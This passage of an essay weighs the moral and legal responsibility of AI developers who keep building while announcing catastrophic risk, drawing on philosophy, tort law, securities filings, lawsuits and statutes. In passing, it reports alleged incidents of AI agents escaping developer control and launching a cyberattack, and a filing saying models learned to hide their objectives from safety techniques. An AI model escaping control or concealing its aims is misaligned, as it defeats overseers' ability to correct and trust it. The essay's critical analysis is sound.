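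By this measure, Appendix A does little to support Anthropic's decision to keep building. Its most demanding conditions are hard to meet, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had met them. The embedded evaluators help more, because they let rivals and governments learn whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments. But they can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. Each developer needs evidence about the others for a joint pause, so Anthropic's openness will achieve much more if its rivals copy it.

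Anthropic has also made some sacrifices to bring about the conditions. It has campaigned for laws that would bind its rivals and accepted a delay that Amodei considers very substantial. The draft bill that leaked in October counts against Anthropic, since a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could have made a binding slowdown harder to achieve. In November Amodei took a better position, that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees in his December commentary, and would let federal law override state rules on frontier safety only in the narrowest areas that it already covers.

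Mowshowitz's complaint that even Anthropic's standards are far too low also counts against promising to match careful competitors. If he is right, all the developers could meet one another's standards and still lose control of their systems. A conditional promise can solve the problem of trust between developers, but they also need to know what would make the next system safe.

Anthropic could make a more useful offer than those in Appendix A by promising to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days once OpenAI and Google did the same and evaluators inside all three companies confirmed it. The three could meet that condition without China's cooperation or a new law, and everyone could see whether they had. If Anthropic's lawyers objected that this invited its rivals to make an illegal agreement, Anthropic could ask regulators to approve that one arrangement, a much smaller request than the broad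 exemption the companies have sought.

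## Moral responsibility for a risk one has announced

Suppose a developer correctly calculates that taking part lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.5%. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will approve unless the developer could have done something better. Many other people would also want to know what part the developer played in the danger and whether the people exposed to it had any say.

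### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examined the excuse of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but correctly points out that somebody else will do it if he refuses. This reasoning seems to excuse far too much, including contract killing, since somebody else is always willing to do that too. Yet Glover found it hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

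Another excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter, is easier to answer. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. Similarly, a developer that adds a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of extinction can't call its contribution negligible, because with eight billion people alive, it amounts to 20 million expected deaths.

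The scientist's excuse is that he makes no difference, because an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't defeat this excuse, since the same weapons would get made if everyone took such jobs only under that condition. Glover thinks side effects are a better answer. A scientist who refuses can do more useful work elsewhere, may make the research less respectable among his colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. His choice may also contribute to a spiral in which each person who joins or leaves makes others more likely to follow. But these effects might not outweigh the excuse for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, and in such a case Glover would accept it.

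Glover contrasts his obscure scientist with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal people would have noticed. A frontier developer that left the field because its product was too dangerous would get at least as much attention. Even Coxon, whom few people had heard of, drew public replies from senior colleagues. But some side effects favour staying, because a company at the frontier gets a hearing when it asks for regulation. Glover's argument therefore adds effects for the developer to consider, but doesn't show whether they favour leaving overall.

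Glover also concludes, with some irony, that people who rightly accept the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that others would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. AI developers have published the argument, so any rival can read and repeat it, however careless.

### George and Jim

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague says that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. This is very nearly the "better us than others" argument.

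A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks that is wrong, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do, and not equally responsible for everything we could have stopped others from doing. George has built part of his life around his opposition to such weapons. If he must drop it whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the best consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams calls this an attack on his integrity.

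Williams reaches a different conclusion about his second case. Jim, a visiting botanist, meets a captain who is about to have twenty prisoners shot. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should do it. He adds that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Critics could say the same of a developer that claims its rivals leave it no choice.

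Neither case fits a developer exactly. George would do less harm than his rival because he would work with less zeal, whereas a developer that has to stay at the frontier must work about as hard as the others. The comparison would be closer if George offered to invent better weapons than his rival and store them more carefully. Integrity in Williams' sense also applies more naturally to a company's employees than to the company, which has no life to build around a conviction. The difference from Jim's case is more serious, because the prisoners beg Jim to accept, while most of the people a developer claims to protect have made no such request.

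Glover answers Williams that people who keep their hands clean often do so at other people's expense. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. If a developer's presence did save lives, leaving to keep a clear conscience would have some of the same fault. But Glover also distinguishes judging an act from judging a person, so somebody could admire Coxon for resigning and still think he should have stayed.

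### Harms that several developers cause together

A developer may be at fault for a harm that would have happened without it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made any difference, but it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

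He defines the group that does the harm as the smallest group of people who, had they all acted differently, would have left the victim unharmed. In another example, X gives a man poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once, and Y does this because the man is about to die anyway. Only X is guilty, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

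A developer that justifies itself by pointing to its rivals is claiming, like Y in Parfit's example, that its act made no difference. Whether that excuses it depends on what it would have done if the rivals had stopped. Suppose two developers are each building a system that will kill everyone. If both would have built theirs regardless, they are like the two gunmen, and neither can use the other as an excuse. If the first would have stopped had the second not been building, only the second is guilty on Parfit's test. Good evidence that a developer would stop if others did therefore bears on its guilt as well as its intentions. But if each is building only because the other is, either could have saved everyone by stopping, so neither can say that it made no difference.

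Parfit adds that doing the best you can, given what others do, may not be enough. If you could have persuaded your group to do better, you should have. So even a developer whose best response to its rivals is to race should try to arrange a joint slowdown.

Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. He argued that groups make no decisions beyond those of their members, so each person should choose the act with the best expected results. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson denied that consequentialists had made a mistake, while Eggleston defended Parfit's original claim but thought it implied that merely taking part can matter morally.

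Developers fare little better under the later view, because they seldom know that their actions make no difference, and even a small chance of making a difference counts. In the book, Parfit gives the example of a nuclear engineer, who would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The same chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

A good outcome would not prove that the developer had been right to deploy, either. In the 1988 draft, ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts, nobody knows which, and rescuers can close one of three gates. Closing the first saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine for certain. The rescuers should close the third, although they know that one of the other two would save all ten. Somebody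 who closed the first and saved all ten would have been lucky. Likewise, a developer that took an unjustified risk would have been lucky if its system turned out to be controllable.

### The lesser evil

Firefighters may burn a farmer's field to stop a forest fire from reaching a town. Philosophers who accept that preventing a greater harm can justify causing a lesser one usually set conditions. The greater harm must really be coming, there must be no better way to prevent it, and the person who appeals to this justification should not have helped to create the threat.

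The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes much the same case for developers in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a 2025 essay on taking a job there. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in this. He doesn't believe that AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone in building superintelligence. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else would build it anyway, and he warns that people can misuse this argument, for example because they want to be part of the action.

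Others are plainly building powerful AI, so the threat, like the fire, is real. But a developer claims to prevent only the extra danger of someone else building it less carefully, which was half a percentage point in the example that opened this section. A smaller benefit might justify the developer's decision than would justify burning the field, because the farmer loses so that the town can be saved, whereas a developer endangers the same people it hopes to protect. Half a percentage point is still too small, because it is no larger than the likely error in the developer's estimate.

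The condition that there is no better option applies to each decision separately, so even if shutting down would be worse than carrying on, a short delay might be better than either. Carlsmith sees a clear solution in principle, which is to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should stop alone, because some competitors seem determined to continue regardless. This reasonably answers the demand for a unilateral shutdown, but it doesn't excuse a developer that neglects less drastic precautions or resists a joint halt. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out at some point, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

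Developers do worst on the last condition. OpenAI and Anthropic both helped to create the race they now describe as a constraint. Carlsmith grants that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful role in speeding up AI and mentions Amodei's early work on OpenAI's GPT models.

A developer that helped create the risk may still be right to continue. An arsonist whose fire threatens a town should burn a field if that would save the town. But he can't use the emergency to excuse the damage, because he caused the emergency, and he should bear more of the burden of ending it than his neighbours do. For a developer, the equivalent would be to accept larger commercial losses to slow the race than it asks of companies that joined later.

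### Complicity

Causing harm is different from contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin analyse such contributions in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). An accomplice need not carry out the wrong or even want it to happen. The accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they contribute to it, whether they act freely and knowingly, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

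Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice overall. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies looked after refugees in camps in Zaire that were controlled by some of the killers, who took some of the aid. An agency that stayed may have been right to do so, but it was still responsible for helping the killers.

If a developer's own model escaped control, the developer would be responsible as the one that built and ran it, not as an accomplice. It can, however, be complicit in what its rivals do, for example by publishing methods that help them move faster. When a developer adds up the total risk, it counts both kinds of danger together, though it is more directly responsible for the first.

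Complicity is a more natural worry for employees. Carlsmith assumes by default that someone who joins an institution strengthens whatever it is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. Particular work can have the opposite effect, and he hoped that his work on the document that became Claude's constitution would. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He also says he could work there even if it didn't. He leaves mostly open whether that would be permissible, and relies on a strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to work at AI companies. An intuition about people one knows and respects is fairly weak evidence on this question.

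Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would suggest more approval of the company than he feels, and he published the essay partly to prevent that. Owning shares in the company is a harder problem. In the discussion below *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why somebody who might have to judge a model unsafe should own shares that would lose value if he did. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to keep reviewing the decision. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this probably makes his position worse because it gives him a personal interest in the company's success.

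### Risks that nobody agreed to

Like Coxon, Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose a risk like this on everyone alive, even though he believes Anthropic probably makes things better. People can object to a risk that somebody imposes on them without asking, even if it replaces a slightly larger one.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. He allows an exception when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Without some such exception, people would need consent from everyone they put at risk before driving a car or lighting a gas stove.

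Defenders of AI developers can appeal to the same exception, since ordinary life imposes risks everywhere and people who never agreed to the danger from AI will also share in its cures and cheaper goods. But the risks of driving are much smaller and more evenly shared. About one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade is over 1% a year, at least 80 times the risk from driving, though no single developer is responsible for all of it. Most people at risk from cars also drive or ride in them, while very few of the people at risk from AI own any part of an AI company. Drivers also have to follow rules that somebody else made, whereas AI developers have mostly written their own safety rules.

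Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. They compare individuals' complaints one at a time rather than adding them up. Whether this favors caution depends on what AI has to offer. Suppose a superintelligent AI would give everyone 20 extra years of life through better medicine. Suppose also that launching it now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone at once, and that waiting ten years would halve that risk.

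- A ten-year-old with 70 years left expects 81 more years if the launch is now and 86 if it is in ten years.
- An eighty-year-old with eight years left expects about 25 more years if the launch is now and only eight if it is in ten years.

On these numbers, the older person has the stronger complaint, because she loses far more by waiting than the child loses by not waiting. If waiting three years halved the risk, both would be better off waiting. This fits Carlsmith's view that even people who care only about themselves would probably do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years.

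The prospect of benefiting from AI doesn't amount to consent to its risks, just as a patient can refuse an operation that would help. But developers can't be required to get everyone's consent, since that would give each of eight billion people a veto, and the eighty-year-old has not consented to a delay. Developers could reasonably seek a decision by institutions that answer to the people at risk.

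The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Carlsmith told a reader that he had not signed, mainly because he wanted to think through how much public support an otherwise safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. That doubt is fair for a safe technology, but he considers the one developers are working on unsafe, and no legislature has voted to accept a risk of this size on its citizens' behalf.

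### What the admission changes

A developer that announces a danger gives other people a chance to respond. Legislators can regulate, employees can leave and customers can go elsewhere. The developer has therefore behaved better than one that knows of the danger and hides it, and probably better than one that avoids finding out.

The announcement also removes the excuse of ignorance. After what Hubinger and Pachocki wrote, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could claim that nobody had foreseen a loss of control. Knowing about the danger makes carrying on more blameworthy, and a developer that keeps quiet may know just as much. Publishing the warning mainly makes the knowledge easier to prove, though this may seem unfair to candid developers and might teach companies to say less.

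Warnings shift some responsibility to the people who receive them, but only if those people can avoid the danger. When a quarry puts up a sign before blasting, walkers can turn back. No individual can avoid an AI system that might kill everyone, so people can protect themselves only by acting together, mostly through governments. A developer that warns the public and then lobbies for weak laws makes it harder for people to act on the warning.

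An apology goes further than a disclosure, because the person apologising admits to having wronged somebody and normally implies that they will stop or make amends. Anthropic comes close to apologising in its 2026 constitution for Claude, where it concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but still accepts full responsibility for its own actions. It also apologises to any of its AI models that it may already have harmed. That apology is not addressed to the people at risk, and it would sound strange if it were, because Anthropic would be apologising for a risk it was still imposing on them.

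Carlsmith's own version of the concession is blunter. He thinks that in a wiser world, no company now trying to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, would be allowed to. Both versions place much of the blame on circumstances, and a company in a bad situation deserves some allowance. But Anthropic and its rivals are responsible for a large part of those circumstances, since they create much of the commercial pressure.

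Disclosing a risk or apologising for it does not give someone permission to impose it. Only the people at risk, or somebody entitled to act for them, can give that permission. If a neighbour says he will store explosives in his cellar, and adds that the man across the street would store them less carefully, you may be glad to know, but you have not agreed to it, even if he is right about the other man.

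## Legal consequences of a risk one has announced

American courts impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for a few abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Someone whose stored explosives destroyed a street would probably have to pay for the damage, however carefully he had stored them. Courts have not generally treated software this way, so a person harmed by an AI system will usually have to show that its developer was at fault.

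### Negligence and the Hand formula

A developer is negligent if it owes people a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and harms them as a result. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke adrift and sank while its attendant was ashore. If a precaution costs *B*, and it would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has a probability *P*, leaving it out is negligent when

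*B* < *P* × *L*.

Most precautions reduce the probability of harm rather than eliminate it, so *P* is the size of that reduction. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost $300 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would save an expected $500 million, so skipping it would be negligent. If the delay cut the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, it would save an expected $200 million, and the developer could reasonably release on time.

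Juries rarely do this calculation. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many judges follow, tells them to weigh the same three factors without multiplying them. Juries also judge a developer by what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so it can't escape liability by saying it was unsure of the risk.

Negligence law controls how carefully people do something much better than whether they do it at all, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Courts ask whether a driver was careful, but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. If Hubinger is right that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, the most important precaution may be not building it, and courts are reluctant to call the decision to build it negligent.

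The other weakness is that the law acts mainly after the harm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that the prospect of damages can't properly deter a developer from risking a disaster that is too large for it to pay for, or that leaves nobody to sue. He would let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

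### Recklessness and proof of knowledge

A person is negligent if they fail to notice a danger they should have noticed, and reckless if they notice it and carry on anyway. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template for their criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. In civil cases, a similar finding can expose a company to punitive damages.

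A published warning helps to prove that the developer was conscious of the risk. Courts normally exclude statements made outside the courtroom, but they admit a party's own statements as evidence against it. Amodei speaks for Anthropic, so his essays would probably qualify. Hubinger's post might not qualify in a California state court, where an employee generally needs authority to speak for the company on the subject. Federal courts more readily admit what employees say about their own work.

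A developer's general warnings prove only that it knew of a risk in general. Pachocki's doubts about future models don't show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would give someone bad medical advice. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face incident, connects warnings and harm more closely. It alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. If the state proves these allegations, the specific facts will be much better evidence of recklessness than the years of warnings.

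The risk must also be unjustifiable, which a developer can more easily dispute. The Code's commentary gives the example of a justified risk taken by a surgeon who knows an operation will probably kill the patient but reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. Under the Restatement, conduct is reckless only if the precaution was so small a burden, compared with the danger, that leaving it out shows indifference. Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos would help it rebut a claim of indifference. A developer that had left its agents unmonitored to save a little time would find that much harder.

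### "Others would have done it" in court

Hand also wrote the classic opinion rejecting the defense that a company was as careful as its rivals. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Other developers' practices are therefore evidence of what reasonable care requires, but not conclusive evidence.

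If a rival's system did no damage, a developer can't deny causing harm by arguing that the rival's system would have done the same. If one company's model shuts down a hospital, it is no defence that another company's model might have done so a year later. If two systems cause the damage together, and either alone would have been enough, the Restatement treats both as causes, as courts have done when two fires merged and burned down a house. The law here is close to Parfit's view of the two gunmen.

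The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway carries more weight when a court sets damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy fell from a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company owed little or nothing for his death. To use this reasoning, a developer would have to show that another disaster was already about to cause the same harm, which is much harder than showing that rivals were building similar models.

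Criminal law also recognises a lesser-evil defence, but developers would again find one of its conditions hard to meet. The Model Penal Code denies the defence to someone who recklessly created the emergency and is charged with a crime of recklessness.

On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. In their complaint, the groups object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable" (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that practices such as recursive self-improvement are unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law. No court had ruled when the suit was reported.

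The groups use the companies' warnings as their main evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The only Meta statement it cites is Mark Zuckerberg's milder remark about making sure that people keep control of superintelligence. It then says the defendants "are not wrong". But knowing about a danger does not by itself make an activity unlawful. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property, which will be difficult when the worst harm lies in the future.

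### What the investor warnings protect

Anthropic gave its most formal warnings on 26 October, in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also says that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that its models contribute to its research.

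Other passages in the filing come close to the admissions that Hubinger and Pachocki made. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Anthropic also says the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that compulsory insurance will make developers careful.

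American securities law rewards this candour. Companies selling shares must tell investors about the main risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an important misstatement or omission in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to mislead them or was careless. A company has a good defence against investors who complain about a danger it clearly described. Judges may also decide that a specific warning stops an optimistic forecast from being misleading. Congress gave companies wider protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so the warnings matter more in Anthropic's case.

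The protection has limits because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. A federal appeals court let suits against Alphabet and Facebook go ahead partly on that ground. Anthropic avoided this mistake in at least one case. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that the company disclosed the break-ins that occurred during its cyber tests.

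The law punishes companies much more for omitting risks than for listing too many, so a long list is weak evidence of what the company expects. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that such lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. He may be right, because disclosure rules cover harm to shareholders, and extinction doesn't fit easily into that category.

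These warnings protect Anthropic only from lawsuits by its shareholders. Someone whose hospital is shut down by an AI system has not bought shares or accepted any risk, and the warnings may even help that person sue. Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November, and two days later the advocacy groups quoted its passage about insurers in their complaint.

### The states' suits over assurances of safety

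On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, particularly to children. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions.

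In their suits, the states also treat some of OpenAI's promises as part of a façade, including its non-profit status, which they call largely abandoned, and an unfulfilled pledge to put more computing power into safety research. A promise that reassured the public can thus later be used as evidence of deception. On loss of control, the states cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

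OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that the company introduced in August, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

OpenAI can't easily answer these suits by pointing to its executives' warnings, because a parent who reads that superintelligence may escape control learns nothing about whether a chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old. California goes further in its complaint, citing the warnings as evidence that the company knew of the danger and the assurances as evidence that it misled people. A developer is probably in the weakest legal position when it warns about AI in general but reassures people about its own products without good evidence.

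### What statutes require before a developer proceeds

Three sets of rules now deal directly with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | What the developer must decide | Exception for careless rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether its safeguards are adequate under its own published framework | None in the law, but a developer could put one in its framework |
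| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | None in the law, with the same gap |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties behind it since August 2026 | Whether the risk from the model is acceptable | None |

SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risks, including a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must follow their frameworks, including when they use models internally, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But each developer can choose its own thresholds and change them, provided it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. If a developer's framework allowed it to relax safeguards when a rival did, it could therefore do so without breaking the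 law.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was close to the negligence standard, but applied before the harm instead of after it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's.

Of the three, only the EU code requires a developer to stop. Signatories to its safety chapter must define in advance what risk they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk and the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not continue development, release or use until they have reduced it. Uncertainty thus counts against proceeding, as it did in Pachocki's statement and in Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4. The developer still writes its own criteria, though European officials can challenge them. Anthropic,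 OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the underlying law still applies to it.

Two federal proposals would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, while the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Neither had become law by 4 December.

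### If candour raises liability

A developer's lawyers could conclude from this that its staff should say less about risk. Suppose that publishing a frank risk report raises the company's chance of losing a $2 billion case from 20% to 25%. The report then costs the company an expected $100 million. If regulators catch concealment half the time, the penalty for it must exceed $200 million for disclosure to be cheaper. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Section 11 is a stronger deterrent because investors may recover up to the price they paid for their shares.

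However, staying silent about a risk may not protect a developer from liability. Negligence depends on what a developer should have known, and in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. Internal documents can also come out in court. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a suit alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. If Florida proves this, OpenAI will be in a worse position than if it had disclosed the risks and warnings.

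One answer is to make disclosure compulsory, with penalties large enough to deter concealment and protection for employees who report it. SB 53 already protects such employees. Another is to stop plaintiffs from using certain reports as evidence. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. Injured passengers can still prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could cover incident reports to a regulator but not the underlying logs and emails, since otherwise a company could keep those out of court by including them in a report.

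Weil prefers strict liability for some AI harms. The developer would then pay compensation whether or not it had known of the danger, so a warning would add much less to its liability, though it could still count towards punitive damages. Amodei wants liability to depend on a failure to take reasonable care, and says that complying with regulation should not shield a company. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient on its own. Amodei's standard is less demanding than strict liability and gives developers more reason to keep quiet about what they know. If lawmakers choose it, they will have a greater need for compulsory reporting and protected incident reports.
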